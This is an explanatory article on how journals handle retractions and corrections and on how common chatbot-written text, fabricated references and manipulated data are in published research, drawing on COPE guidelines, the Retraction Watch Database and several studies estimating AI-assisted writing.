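# Machine-generated text, manipulated images and impossible statistics in journal papers: how common they are and how retractions are handled

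## What is a retraction, and who decides on one?

A retraction is a public notice that readers should no longer rely on a published research paper. The paper usually stays online, marked "retracted", so that anyone who has cited it can see what happened to it. Journals have retracted papers for decades, and in the 2020s they have retracted thousands each year. Some of these papers present the same photograph as the result of different experiments, or report averages that no set of answers could produce. Since chatbots such as ChatGPT arrived in late 2022, some also contain chatbot text that an author pasted in without reading it. These faults have different causes. An author may use AI in ways the journal permits, use it carelessly and leave its mistakes in, or fabricate results, with or without AI.

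### Who does what

Authors do the research, write it up and send the manuscript to a journal. An editor, often a working scientist in the field, sends it to a few peer reviewers, who are other specialists and generally unpaid. The reviewers advise on whether to publish, usually without seeing the laboratory records behind the manuscript, and the editor decides. A publisher, which is a company or learned society, runs the journal and often many others.

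Walsh, Caron and colleagues, a group of lawyers and research integrity officers, say in *Maintaining the Integrity of the Biomedical Research Record* (2025) that authors have the first duty to report errors in their published work, and that their employer must do so if they don't. The employer, usually a university or hospital, also investigates misconduct, because it most likely holds the records. In the United States, federal rules known as Part 93 set out how institutions funded by the National Institutes of Health must handle an allegation of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. No federal rules require journals to review doubtful data.

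Most large publishers follow the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which has more than 14,500 members in 97 countries. The guidelines are advice with no legal force, but they have wide influence. Walsh and colleagues point out that the US Office of Research Integrity refers editors to the recommendations of a committee of medical journal editors, and that committee refers them to COPE.

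Anyone can start the process. Many complaints come from sleuths, people who look for errors and misconduct in published papers and report them, usually without pay. They often post their findings on PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on a published paper under a name or a pseudonym. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop, blogging as deevybee (2026), disputes the site's reputation among some people for smears. In *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles*, she reports that she had earlier checked 345 comments on papers from UK universities, and all of them kept to the site's rule of facts, logic and publicly verifiable information. She grants that the comments can still be wrong. Much of what sleuths now report comes from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated or low-quality manuscripts, or places on their author lists.

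### What each notice means

A correction, which some journals call an erratum or corrigendum, fixes an error and leaves the rest of the paper standing. Kristin Inman, who manages ethics cases for the American Physiological Society, writes in Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* that a correction is appropriate when the error is small, the conclusions survive it and nobody suspects misconduct. The US National Academies held back a report on corrections and retractions from 19 to 24 November 2026 because of an error of this kind. Some references gave authors the wrong first names, but according to the National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026), the works cited were real and supported the text. Some journals change a published paper without publishing a notice, so readers have no way of knowing about the change. Critics call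 this a stealth correction.

An expression of concern means that a paper may be unreliable but the journal's editors do not yet know whether it is. Editors often issue one during an investigation. Inman also lists cases where the researchers' employer has declined to investigate, or where data that existed at publication no longer exist. The notice can be followed by a correction, a retraction or a finding that the paper needs no change. It can also remain permanently if nobody settles the question.

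A retraction means that the journal no longer stands behind the paper. The main ground is unreliable findings, but Inman's list of COPE's criteria also includes plagiarism, duplicate publication, unethical research, corrupted peer review and authors whose identity no one can verify. A plagiarised paper may report true results, so a retraction does not always show that the findings are false. Readers have to check the notice for the reason.

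Removal goes further and takes the text itself offline. Publishers keep it for unusual cases, such as when leaving the text up could do harm. In May 2026 Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions, reported that an Elsevier journal had removed two 42-year-old papers on cesium as a cancer treatment. Publishers often use "withdrawal" for an article that they or the authors take back before the final version appears, but some use it as a synonym for retraction.

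### Reliability and guilt

COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) state that the purpose of a retraction is to correct the literature, "not to punish the authors". They note that unreliable data can come from honest error or naive mistakes as well as from misconduct. Many scientists still take a retraction as a verdict on the authors.

Walsh and colleagues explain that a US misconduct proceeding must determine whether, more probably than not, a particular person falsified, fabricated or plagiarised, and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. An editor weighing a retraction needs to determine only whether the data are reliable. So the editor can often finish first, and can be right to retract even if the researchers' employer later clears everyone.

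The stigma persists, and some official advice may feed it. Before their latest revision, COPE's guidelines said that a notice should mention if only some of the authors were to blame. Walsh and colleagues object to this and would have the notice identify the faulty data without mentioning the people. But a co-author who did nothing wrong has an obvious interest in a notice that makes this clear. The National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* favours separating retraction from misconduct. Bishop, who sat on the committee, called this distinction one of the report's main themes, as 文 (2026) reported in *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* for the newspaper China Science Daily.

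### From complaint to notice

COPE publishes its procedures as flowcharts, one for each kind of complaint. If a reader tells a journal that two panels of a figure show the same photograph, the editor's steps are set out in *Inappropriate image manipulation in a published article* (2024). The editor thanks the reader, explains how the journal will investigate, and may ask another reviewer for a second opinion. If someone has obviously edited part of the picture, such as by cloning or rotating a patch, and the change affects the conclusions, the editor can consider retraction at once.

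Otherwise the editor writes to the corresponding author, copying all the other authors, and explains the concern without accusing anyone. This is a good time to ask for raw data, such as the uncropped photograph or the file from the instrument. The policy in PJOSR's *Data Falsification and Fabrication* suggests requesting the originals whenever a figure looks questionable.

If the authors give a satisfactory explanation, the editor apologizes to them. If the explanation reveals an honest error, the editor publishes a correction when the conclusions still hold and a retraction when they do not. If the authors admit to manipulation, or the editor can establish it by enlarging the image or running software on it, the editor retracts the paper, though a correction may be enough when the manipulation is very minor and most of the results hold. The editor also informs the authors' employer. If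 the evidence stays unclear or the authors never answer, the editor asks the employer for help, considers an expression of concern, and may write again every three to six months. As a last resort, the editor can turn to a funder or regulator.

Under COPE's *Guidance for when institutions are contacted by journals* (2024), the institution should check that the person and the research are affiliated with it, assess or investigate the concern, and send the journal its conclusions. If it confirms a breach before it finishes, it should tell the journal right away if possible, so that the notice isn't delayed.

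The image flowchart applies only to photographs. A complaint about impossible averages, if it amounts to a suspicion that someone made up the data, falls under COPE's *Fabricated data in a published article* (2023), which gives the employer a much larger role. If the authors cannot explain the numbers, the editor asks their employer to investigate. The editor retracts the paper if the employer finds them guilty, apologises if it finds them innocent, and publishes an expression of concern if it does not respond. This fits poorly with the principle that retraction is about reliability, since numbers can be impossible even when nobody committed fraud. An editor who followed only the 2023 flowchart could miss COPE's guidance on cooperation between journals and employers, which says that misleading research may need a notice even when the employer does not uphold the allegation.

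Experts also disagree about whom the editor should contact first. In COPE's charts, the editor starts with the authors. The Office of Research Integrity generally prefers that editors contact the employer before the authors, and Walsh and colleagues agree, because an author with something to hide could tamper with the records before anyone secures them.

Under COPE's guidelines, the editor makes the final decision on whether to retract a paper, whoever investigates it, unless the editor is compromised or has a conflict of interest. The stated aim is to keep business interests out of the decision. Publishers can still help with the investigation, recommend an outcome and sign the notice jointly with the editor.

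### What COPE changed in 2025

COPE first issued retraction guidelines in 2009, revised them in 2019 and published the current version on 4 September 2025, together with separate guidance on expressions of concern. Its chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch (*New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*) that the main reason for the latest revision was systematic abuse of peer review, especially by paper mills. The new version lists fake reviewers, paper mills and citation manipulation as grounds for retraction, and adds a section on batch retractions, in which a journal retracts many papers for the same scheme. A batch can include papers by honest authors, and COPE now recommends that editors offer them a fresh review before the notices appear.

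Undisclosed involvement of AI is now also a ground for retraction, as a form of misrepresentation. The fault is in concealing it, so an author who used AI as the journal allows and disclosed it has not misrepresented anything.

The revision also reverses the advice on waiting. In the 2019 version, COPE advised that retraction was not usually appropriate while an editor was waiting for information such as the result of an employer's investigation. In the 2025 version, it advises that a retraction should not be delayed by such an investigation, or by authors who are slow or refuse to cooperate. Andrew Grey, a sleuth at the University of Auckland, welcomed the change but thought the wording could be clearer.

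Grey also complained that COPE set no deadline. COPE says a notice should appear "as soon as possible" after the editor is convinced, which in practice can mean many months. Chescheir replied that cases vary too much for a fixed limit. The National Academies committee did propose limits, saying editors should finish most reviews of a complaint about a single paper within 12 weeks and nearly all within six months.

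Another addition lets journals name the person who raised the concern, if that person agrees. Several sleuths told Retraction Watch that they cared more about getting unreliable papers out of the literature than about being named.

### How many retractions there are

The usual source for retraction counts is the Retraction Watch Database, built by the news site Retraction Watch and now part of Crossref, the organisation that registers identifiers for scholarly papers. The site's weekly news post, *Weekend reads*, gives a running total, which was more than 38,000 in January 2023 and more than 59,000 on 31 May 2025. Retraction Watch reported more than 65,000 in July 2026, and *Weekend reads* reported more than 68,000 on 14 November 2026.

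Retractions peaked in 2023 at more than 10,000, a record according to the technical university in Hamburg (TUHH, 2026). Much of that peak came from mass retractions by publishers. A chart in The Scientist's *Rising retraction rates* shows almost 8,000 that year in the health and life sciences alone, after a steady climb since 2005. For 2025, *4,500+ Research Papers Were Retracted in 2025* (prabhakarpk, 2026) gives 4,544, including 1,041 from a single journal, but this figure is best treated as rough because it comes from a personal blog. The database grew by about 9,000 retractions between May 2025 and November 2026, or some 6,000 a year. This is not an annual count, because a notice can be added long after its date, but it suggests that retractions have fallen from their peak and remain high.

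Journals also publish more papers than they used to, which explains part of any rise in retractions. Venturi, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, allowed for this by counting retractions per paper and per active author. Both rates doubled about every five years but are still small. *Retraction data are still useless* (2026), a post from the University of Regensburg, puts the share at 0.02 to 0.04% of all articles ever published and around 0.2% today. It compares these figures with estimates that 40 to over 80% of the remaining literature is unreliable. Retractions are a poor sample of what is wrong with published research, whether or not one accepts so wide a range, because they depend on who is looking and how readily a journal acts. A rising rate may mean more bad papers, better policing, or both.

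Totals also depend on what the compiler counts. Bishop's post of February 2026 cites over 134,000 papers in the Problematic Paper Screener, an online tool that collects suspect and retracted articles. That is about twice the Retraction Watch figure. The screener counts "annulled" papers, which include withdrawals and removals as well as retractions. According to Typefi's *What is the Retraction Watch database?*, that database covers not only journal papers but also preprints, book chapters and conference papers.

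The number of retractions depends on which records are counted. In *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions*, Baas (2025) started with the 55,237 items in the Retraction Watch Database in August 2024. He excluded notices that were not retractions, retractions that were clearly not the authors' fault, papers that journals had since republished, and items with no match in the citation index Scopus, which left 39,468. Counting both retracted articles and their retraction notices can inflate the total. RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report* lists 2,191 publications for the journal PLOS ONE, but 1,095 of those are retracted articles and the other 1,096 are the notices retracting them.

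## How many papers contain text that a chatbot plainly wrote?

The largest count so far is 1,362 papers up to September 2024. Artur Strzelecki of the University of Economics in Katowice compiled it by searching for sentences that a chatbot addresses to its user, which authors had pasted in with the rest of its answer. Only 89 of the papers were in journals that rank in the upper half of their field by citations. Anyone with a search engine can look for these sentences, whereas retraction totals depend on what journals decide to act on. The method finds only papers whose authors did not read what they pasted, so the true number is certainly higher.

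### Searching for the phrases

ChatGPT was trained on text written up to a certain date, and answers from its early versions often included the caveat "as of my last knowledge update". When a user asked for something it could not look up, it might reply "I don't have access to real-time data" or refer to itself "as an AI language model". Its answers often began with "Certainly, here is". Early versions also showed a "Regenerate response" button under each answer, and a user who selected the whole answer could copy the button's label with it.

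To find papers with such leftovers, a searcher enters one of the phrases in quotation marks in Google Scholar, a free search engine for scholarly writing. The searcher has to exclude papers that mention ChatGPT, since many of them study chatbots and quote them on purpose. The searcher then reads the passage around each remaining hit, because some of the phrases are older than ChatGPT. According to the news service Science in Poland, these occasionally appeared in earlier papers, mostly as dialogue in qualitative studies. An interviewee can easily say "I don't have access to" something.

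Checking search results by hand can rule out most of them. *The Latest Crisis* (2024), a post on the scholarly publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, reports three searches for chatbot phrases in Dimensions, a database of research papers. "Certainly, here is" appeared in ten articles, eight of them about ChatGPT. "As of my last knowledge update" appeared in six, four of them about ChatGPT. "I don't have access to real-time data" appeared in three, all about ChatGPT or AI. That left four suspect papers out of nearly 5.7 million.

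The count also depends heavily on the database. By March 2024, a Google Scholar search for "as of my last knowledge update" returned 115 results, according to 404 Media's *Scientific Journals Are Publishing Papers With AI-Generated Text*. Dimensions had six by the same month, but that search covered only research and review articles, while Google Scholar also includes theses, preprints and much else. Some of the 115 were papers that studied the chatbot's words rather than cases of careless pasting, according to Popular Science's *AI-generated nonsense is leaking into scientific journals*.

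Raw hits are also a poor guide to growth. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* reports that the same phrase appeared once in 2020 and 136 times in 2022 across four databases. But OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so nearly all of those papers would have to have been written and published within a month if ChatGPT wrote them. Perhaps the databases gave some papers the wrong year. The magazine also warned that it could not filter out studies of AI.

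### Strzelecki's catalogue

Strzelecki published his count in *Learned Publishing* in January 2025. He searched Google Scholar for phrases typical of chatbots, excluded papers that mentioned ChatGPT or declared its use, and checked the rest by hand. *This is not how generative AI should be used in research* (2026), a post on an economics blog, gives his total as 1,362. The button label "Regenerate response" alone appeared more than a hundred times.

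Strzelecki then examined the 89 papers in well-cited journals. Of these, 64 were in journals in the top quarter of their field, and 28 were in the top tenth. Two of the journals were in the 99th percentile. According to Strzelecki's abstract, reproduced by Price (2025) in *Journal Article*, most of the papers he identified were in medicine and computer science, and other researchers had already begun to cite many of them.

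The 89 papers make up about 0.0036%, or one in 28,000, of the more than 2.5 million articles in the citation index Scopus. (The blog post gives 0.000035%, which is a hundred times too low.) So blatant cases are very rare in the journals that researchers mostly read. They are more common elsewhere, since 1,273 of Strzelecki's 1,362 papers fell outside the well-cited group. 404 Media had a similar impression in 2024. According to Popular Science's summary of its report, most of the examples came from small outlets that publish quickly, often for a fee and without careful peer review.

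The list of 89 includes many papers from Elsevier and Springer and several from MDPI and Frontiers, but it cannot show which publisher checks its papers worst. The blog post's author notes that Elsevier and Springer publish a great many articles, and a large publisher will have more of these cases than an equally careful small one.

### Academ-AI

Another catalogue, Academ-AI, covers more kinds of evidence. Alex Glynn, an assistant professor at the University of Louisville's health sciences library, runs it. Stanford METRICS's *Alex Glynn* describes it as an ongoing project with hundreds of examples. It covers journals, conference proceedings and textbooks, and includes a text only if it shows signs of a chatbot, usually in its wording, and does not declare that the authors used one. Glynn first analysed 500 examples and had extended the analysis to 768 by November 2025.

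The table gives the share of the first 500 examples that had each of four features. Some examples had more than one.

| Feature of the published text | How it gets there | Share of the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks to "you", for instance asking for more details | The chatbot is answering its user | 13.8% |
| Contains "Regenerate response" | The author copied a button label | 11.6% |
| Refers to itself as a language model | The chatbot is explaining its limits | 8.6% |
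| Mentions having no access to some data | The chatbot is explaining its limits | 8.6% |

One medical case report contains an apology, in the middle of a summary of injuries to a baby's liver vessels, for having no access to patient data, "as I am an AI language model".

More than half of the 500 examples had none of these features, even assuming that no example had two. Glynn recognised those by other signs. Some are about as strong, such as a reference to a last knowledge update. Others are weaker, such as a chatty tone or an "I" where a research paper would not normally have one. Glynn calls the cases suspected because a human could have written some of these passages.

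About one in five of the first 500 examples were published by a major publisher with an explicit policy against undeclared AI text. Glynn also found that the journals involved were more likely to charge authors a publication fee than other journals in the Directory of Open Access Journals, and their fees were higher. They also had higher citation scores than other journals in SCImago, a public ranking. The same pattern held for the 768 examples. Glynn finds this troubling because these journals should have the money and expertise to catch such errors.

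Glynn's comparison seems to conflict with Strzelecki's finding that most cases are in little-cited outlets, but both can be true. Glynn compared citation scores, which leaves out the most obscure outlets because they have none. Widely read journals also have more readers who might notice a stray phrase and report it. The comparison is good evidence that respected and expensive journals publish these papers, but weaker evidence that they do so more often than others.

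### A battery paper and a button label

The best-known case is an article on lithium metal batteries published in early 2024 in *Surfaces and Interfaces*, an Elsevier journal. Its introduction began with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". The paper had several authors, and an editor, reviewers and production staff had all handled it. The journal retracted the article after the line spread widely online. The line is strong evidence that a chatbot drafted at least part of the introduction and that nobody read it carefully, but it is not evidence for or against the battery measurements.

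In March 2024, *PLOS ONE* published a study comparing blended learning, which mixes online and classroom teaching, with traditional instruction. Its reference list contained the words "regenerate response". The editors checked the list and found that 18 of the 76 references did not appear to exist. They retracted the paper the following month. The retraction notice mentions only one tool that the authors said they had used, the writing assistant Grammarly.

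Chatbots are known to invent references because they produce text by predicting what is likely to come next, and a plausible title and list of authors may not belong to a real work. An invented reference does more harm than a copied label because it makes a claim appear to be supported by a source that doesn't exist. But the paper was caught because of the label. If the authors had left it out when they copied the answer, the 18 references might still be in the literature, since peer review, copyediting and typesetting had all missed them.

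The same label can also have a harmless explanation. In a correction in the journal *Toxins*, the authors explained that they had ChatGPT edit the English of some newly added text and, in their haste, forgot to delete the button's words. Journals commonly permit that kind of help if authors declare it. Authors often add text in response to reviewers' comments, and the reviewers may not see the paper again. In some cases, then, the phrase may have arrived after most of the checking was over, although according to the blog post on Strzelecki's work, every stage of checking is to blame for letting such phrases through.

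The phrase alone does not distinguish the *Toxins* paper from the *PLOS ONE* paper. A phrase search would miss papers by the blog post's author, who drafts with ChatGPT too but rewrites everything it produces and declares its use to journals. A hit is best treated as a reason to check the rest of the paper, starting with the references.

### What journals did about the papers

Journals have corrected or retracted few of these papers. Of the first 500 Academ-AI examples, 15 (3.0%) had changed after publication. Journals retracted six, formally corrected five and made stealth corrections, meaning changes without notice, to five. One paper is in both correction counts because it received a stealth correction and later a formal one. When Glynn analysed 768 examples, journals had still corrected only an extremely small minority.

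When journals retracted papers, they did so fairly quickly. The median time from publication was 50 days, compared with 120 days for a correction, though with so few cases the difference could be chance. The fastest retraction took three days, but it was for a Frontiers article with AI-generated figures, including an anatomically impossible rat, rather than leftover text. These medians exclude the 485 papers on which journals had taken no action, so they are a poor guide to how long a reader who reports such a paper should expect to wait. The 3.0% also doesn't measure how often complaints succeed, because the catalogue can include papers that nobody has reported to the journal.

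The formal corrections were often poor. Only one of the five brought the article into line with the publisher's own policy on declaring AI:

- *Toxins* removed the stray text but did not add a declaration to the article.
- *Resources Policy*, an Elsevier journal, put the chatbot's words in brackets and also left out a declaration.
- *Annals of Medicine and Surgery* declared the use of AI in its erratum, but left the article as it was.
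- The *European Journal of Mass Spectrometry* announced that it had updated the acknowledgements to disclose ChatGPT. The article contained no such disclosure, and the chatbot's text was still there.
- *Information Fusion* got it right, after first changing the article without a notice.

Readers may not find an explanation in the notices. Only four of the 11 retraction and correction notices identified ChatGPT. Another referred to "nonstandard phrases" and did not mention AI. The case report on the baby's injuries was removed for a different reason, and its notice mentions the undisclosed use of AI only as a further breach of policy.

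### Machine-made text before ChatGPT

People were searching for machine-generated text in papers long before ChatGPT. In 2005 three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released SCIgen, a program that fills sentence templates with random computer science jargon and adds meaningless graphs and references. They wanted to show that some conferences would accept anything, and one accepted a SCIgen paper. Other people then submitted SCIgen papers as real research. In 2014 the publishers Springer and IEEE withdrew more than 120 papers after the computer scientist Cyril Labbé identified them as SCIgen output. He could recognize them because the templates produce the same phrases repeatedly.

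Paraphrasing software leaves a different trace. Authors can use it to hide copied text from plagiarism checkers by replacing words with synonyms. It replaces words even within technical terms, so "artificial intelligence" may come out as "counterfeit consciousness". Sleuths call the results tortured phrases, which HKUST Library's *Papers with Evidence of AI Writing* defines as scientific concepts distorted into meaningless strings of words.

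Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, keeps a list of these phrases. His Problematic Paper Screener searches the literature for them and for SCIgen's stock wording, then flags papers that people have to read and judge. Cabanac has also searched for chatbot phrases and posted the results on PubPeer. Retraction Watch keeps a running list based on his search strategy, *Papers and peer reviews with evidence of ChatGPT writing*. According to The Scholarly Kitchen, the list had 77 entries in March 2024, from publishers including Elsevier, Springer Nature, MDPI, PLOS, Frontiers, Wiley, IEEE and Sage, and needed further sorting.

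Sometimes a phrase is clearly wrong but its origin is uncertain. Several papers refer to "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist. The term seems to have arisen when software digitising a 1950s article read straight across two columns, joining "vegetative" in one to "electron microscopy" in the other. Mistranslation may explain some later uses, since the Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" look almost the same. Language models have since learned the phrase from their training text and can reproduce it. An author who uses it today may have relied on a chatbot, a translation program or an earlier bad paper.

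### Why the true number is higher

A phrase search finds only the wording on its list, and only in papers whose full text the search engine can read. It also misses papers from which the journal has already quietly deleted the phrase. But most of what it misses is probably text that authors tidied up before submitting. Deleting "Certainly, here is" is much quicker than checking 76 references. Glynn worries that as the phrases become well known, careless authors will learn to delete them without checking their references, which would make their papers look better but no more reliable.

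An early estimate suggests that this hidden part is far larger than the visible one. In *Almost Nobody Is Using ChatGPT to Write Academic Science Papers (Yet)*, Desaire, Isom and Hua (2024) used a program that recognises writing style to assess 19,000 introductions published in ten MDPI journals in 2023 and early 2024. They estimated that ChatGPT had written or significantly edited 1 to 3% of them, hundreds of times Strzelecki's share for well-cited journals. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the higher one includes competent editing, which many journals allow, whereas Strzelecki was counting blunders.

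Authors' declarations are little help in estimating how many papers contain AI-written text. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* reports that nearly all of the 5,114 journals in one survey allowed AI for writing and editing, but authors declared it in only 0.1% of papers. The researchers suggest that authors may fear harsher scrutiny if they admit to using it.

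The method also finds fewer papers as chatbots change. Many chatbots can now search the web, so they have less reason to warn that their knowledge stops at a certain date, and ChatGPT no longer has a button labelled "Regenerate response". Repeating Strzelecki's searches on papers from 2026 could easily produce fewer hits than he got, even if authors had become no more careful.

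## How much of the literature is written with AI, and how often are its errors left in?

By December 2025, about nine in ten biomedical papers showed signs that a chatbot had written or edited some of their text, according to an estimate from August 2026. References to works that do not exist, which show that nobody checked the chatbot's output, are much rarer. A large audit found them in one in 277 journal papers in early 2026, though its method probably missed many.

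### Estimating AI use from ordinary words

An author who deletes "Certainly, here is" from a chatbot's answer usually keeps its choice of words. Chatbots overuse certain words, known as marker words, which can be unusual, like "delves", or common, like "these" and "potential". A marker word in a single paper doesn't prove that a chatbot was used, but a sudden rise in its use across a million papers needs an explanation.

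Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, analysed 1,194,287 English-language papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They used 379 marker words, which Kobak and other colleagues had identified in an earlier study as suddenly more common in abstracts in 2024. None of the words is specific to a research topic, so a new disease or technique would not explain the rise.

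For each month from 2018 to 2022, before chatbots came into wide use, they calculated the share of papers that contained each word. They then fitted a straight line to each word's 60 monthly shares and extended it to the end of 2025 to predict how common the word would have been if people had gone on writing as before.

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, 17 percentage points more than the 33% the line predicted. The share of abstracts with AI help must be larger than 17%, because authors also use AI on abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway. Of every 100 abstracts, 67 would not have contained the word without AI. The extra 17 must come from those 67, so at least 25% of the 67 had AI help. If authors use AI just as often on the other 33, at least 25% of all abstracts had AI help.

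In the general formula, q is the share of papers that contain the word, h is the share the line predicts, and a is the share of papers with AI help that contain it.

Share with AI help = (q − h) / (a − h)

Nobody can directly observe *a*, the share of chatbot-edited abstracts that contain "these", but it cannot be more than 1. Setting *a* to 1 gives a minimum of 0.17/0.67, or 25%, for the share of abstracts edited with chatbots. If only some of the edited abstracts contain "these", the true share is higher.

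### From one word to 89% of papers

Counting papers that contain at least one word from a set gives a better minimum, but the result depends on the set. The 200 rarest marker words gave a minimum of only 11% for abstracts in December 2025, because many AI-edited abstracts contain none of them. Adding words that are more common catches more of those abstracts. But if the words are too common, nearly every human-written paper contains at least one, so AI use can hardly raise the share of papers that do.

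Holzwarth and colleagues tried 19 cut-offs between rare and common words, discarded those that gave unstable results, and kept the one that gave the highest minimum share of AI-assisted papers. Almost all papers from 2025 contained at least one word from the resulting set. They reasoned that almost all AI-assisted papers must contain one too, so the minimum is close to the true share. They estimated that 89% of full papers in December 2025 were AI-assisted, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Their estimates for whole years were 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025.

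They also tested the procedure on simulated papers for which they had set the share of AI help themselves, and its estimates were always within 2 percentage points of the true share. This is good evidence that the arithmetic works, but it tells us little about how accurate the procedure is for real authors, because the simulated humans never changed their vocabulary.

A paper counts towards the 89% if any part of its main text shows signs of AI. The table gives the estimates for December 2025, first for each whole section and then for a random 255-word passage, about the length of an abstract.

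| Part of the paper | Whole part | Random 255-word passage |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| All four main sections together | 89% | 40% |

Counting passages is a fairer way to compare sections, since a long section gives authors more chances to use AI. Authors were about twice as likely to use it for a passage in the Discussion, where they interpret their findings, as for one in the Methods. Across the main text, 40% of passages showed AI help. So in a typical paper from late 2025, a chatbot probably worked on some passages but not others.

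The estimates vary widely by the first author's country. For 2025 as a whole, they were highest in South Korea (85%), China (82%) and Taiwan (80%) and lowest in the UK (28%), with the United States at 39%. The combined estimate was 37% for countries where most people speak English as a first language and 72% for all others. The figures for English-speaking countries are less certain because their authors already used marker words so often that there was little room for an increase. In 2022, 92% of their papers contained at least one word from the set that the researchers used for this comparison, against 79% elsewhere. By 2025, the shares were 96% and 95%.

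### Why earlier estimates were lower

Kobak and colleagues (2025) estimated that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024 were written with AI help. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, estimated the share at about 12% of papers across all fields in 2024. A newer method gives 31% of abstracts and 52% of full papers for the same year.

Kobak's earlier study used the simple difference between the observed and predicted shares, which for "these" would be 17% instead of 25%. The result was meant as a minimum. Gray's method is even more cautious. He chose eight words, including "crucial", "pivotal" and "additionally", and counted only papers that contained at least two of them. To predict the count for 2024, he assumed that the fastest yearly growth between 2016 and 2022 had continued. He expected about 850,000 papers and found 1.58 million.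 As a check, he ran the same search for "red", "blue" and "yellow", which chatbots would not be expected to overuse, and found no unusual rise.

Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the difference to the use of plain gaps. In Gray's case, that can explain only part of it, because correcting his figure the way they corrected the one for "these" would raise it from 12% to about 14%. Most of the rest probably comes from AI-assisted papers that contain fewer than two of his eight words. Gray also covered fields such as history, law and philosophy, where the use of marker words has grown much less than in the sciences.

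### Have people changed their own vocabulary?

The main weakness of all these estimates is that people may have started to use words typical of chatbots themselves. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) looked for this in 22.1 million words of unscripted conversation from science and technology podcasts. These words became moderately more common after 2022, while their synonyms showed no consistent change. The speakers were not reading out chatbot text, so some of the rise in papers may also come from people's own word choices.

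Other authors have presumably deleted the best-known marker words from AI-edited text, which would make the estimates too low. After researchers publicised "delve" and similar words as signs of AI in early 2024, those words stopped spreading or became less common, while less famous marker words kept spreading. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) tracked 14,484 common English words in 2.5 million papers and found that the use of slightly over a thousand had shifted since 2022. Plain words that chatbots avoid, such as "good" and "happen", had declined. As Gray points out, it is harder for an author to put these words back naturally than to delete "delve".

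A third possibility is that the mix of authors has changed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, warns that a shift in vocabulary reflects changes in who writes as well as in how people write. If a growing share of papers came from countries whose authors already used certain words more often, those words would become more common without any AI. A change in authorship cannot explain much of the rise in biomedicine, because marker words also became more common within each of the 20 countries that Holzwarth and colleagues list.

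Ordinary drift in language appears to be small. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, applied a marker-word method to Korean abstracts from before ChatGPT, when the right answer was zero, and found a false signal of at most 2.9 percentage points. This test can't detect habits that people have picked up from chatbots since then. Lee's estimate for Korean abstracts from 2026 also depends heavily on the last step of the calculation. It is 33% with the older type of lower bound and 72% with the estimator that Holzwarth and colleagues introduced.

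Holzwarth and colleagues argue that people change their vocabulary more slowly than a chatbot changes their text. They also point to a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of respondents said they used AI to help with writing. That is compatible with 89% of papers being written with AI help, since most papers have several authors and only one needs to use it. The exact figure is uncertain, but human habits would have to change implausibly fast to explain most of a rise from 19% to 77% in two years.

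### Why software cannot settle a single case

Marker words can't show whether a particular author used AI, since a third of abstracts would contain "these" even if nobody used it. Several companies sell detectors that they say can judge single texts. Lee notes that these detectors are unreliable on edited or paraphrased text and biased against people who write in English as a second language. An editor who relied on one would therefore be most likely to accuse the authors with the best reason to use AI for editing, which journals often permit.

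Different detectors also give different results. Two of them, applied to the same set of abstracts from 2023, found AI text in 7% and 4%. Holzwarth and colleagues left another detector out of their comparison because it reported a lot of AI use in papers older than ChatGPT.

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, ran the detector ZeroGPT on 30 abstracts from each month between 2021 and mid-2025. Its results had a correlation of 0.66 with their main estimate, compared with 0.98 for a marker-word method. They suspect that ZeroGPT misses light editing. Gray cites evidence that people who often use chatbots for writing recognise AI text more accurately than most automatic tools, but no journal could have such readers examine every submission.

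### Do journal policies make a difference?

He and Bu mainly studied whether journals' rules affect how authors use AI. They examined 5,114 journals, all from the top quarter of their fields, and 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. In January 2025, about 70% of the journals had a policy on AI writing. Of these, 3,556 required authors to declare AI use, 27 banned it, and two allowed it without a declaration.

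He and Bu estimated AI use by comparing the adjectives in abstracts with those typical of human and AI writing. AI use grew just as fast in journals with a policy on AI as in journals without one. He and Bu conclude that the policies have failed to restrain AI use, but nearly all of the policies permit it, so there was little reason to expect slower growth. They didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some policies may have been too recent to affect the papers in the study.

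A better test is whether authors declare using AI. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 declarations, which is the 0.1% rate mentioned earlier. The rate rose only from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later. Even then, they estimated that about 40 papers showed signs of AI for each one that declared it. Two thirds of the 76 were in journals with a policy, which is close to those journals' share of all the papers, so the policies do not seem to have made authors much more open. Gray found a similarly low rate in the citation index Web of Science, where 1,551 of about 2.6 million articles from 2024 disclosed the use of AI.

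Authors can leave out a declaration without breaking a rule. Many publishers don't require one for copyediting, and methods based on word counts can't distinguish copyediting from text that a chatbot wrote from scratch. He and Bu's search also could not find declarations made in a cover letter or submission form, which a few journals ask for. The 40 to 1 ratio shows how little readers learn about AI use, but the share of authors who broke their journal's rules could be much smaller than that ratio suggests.

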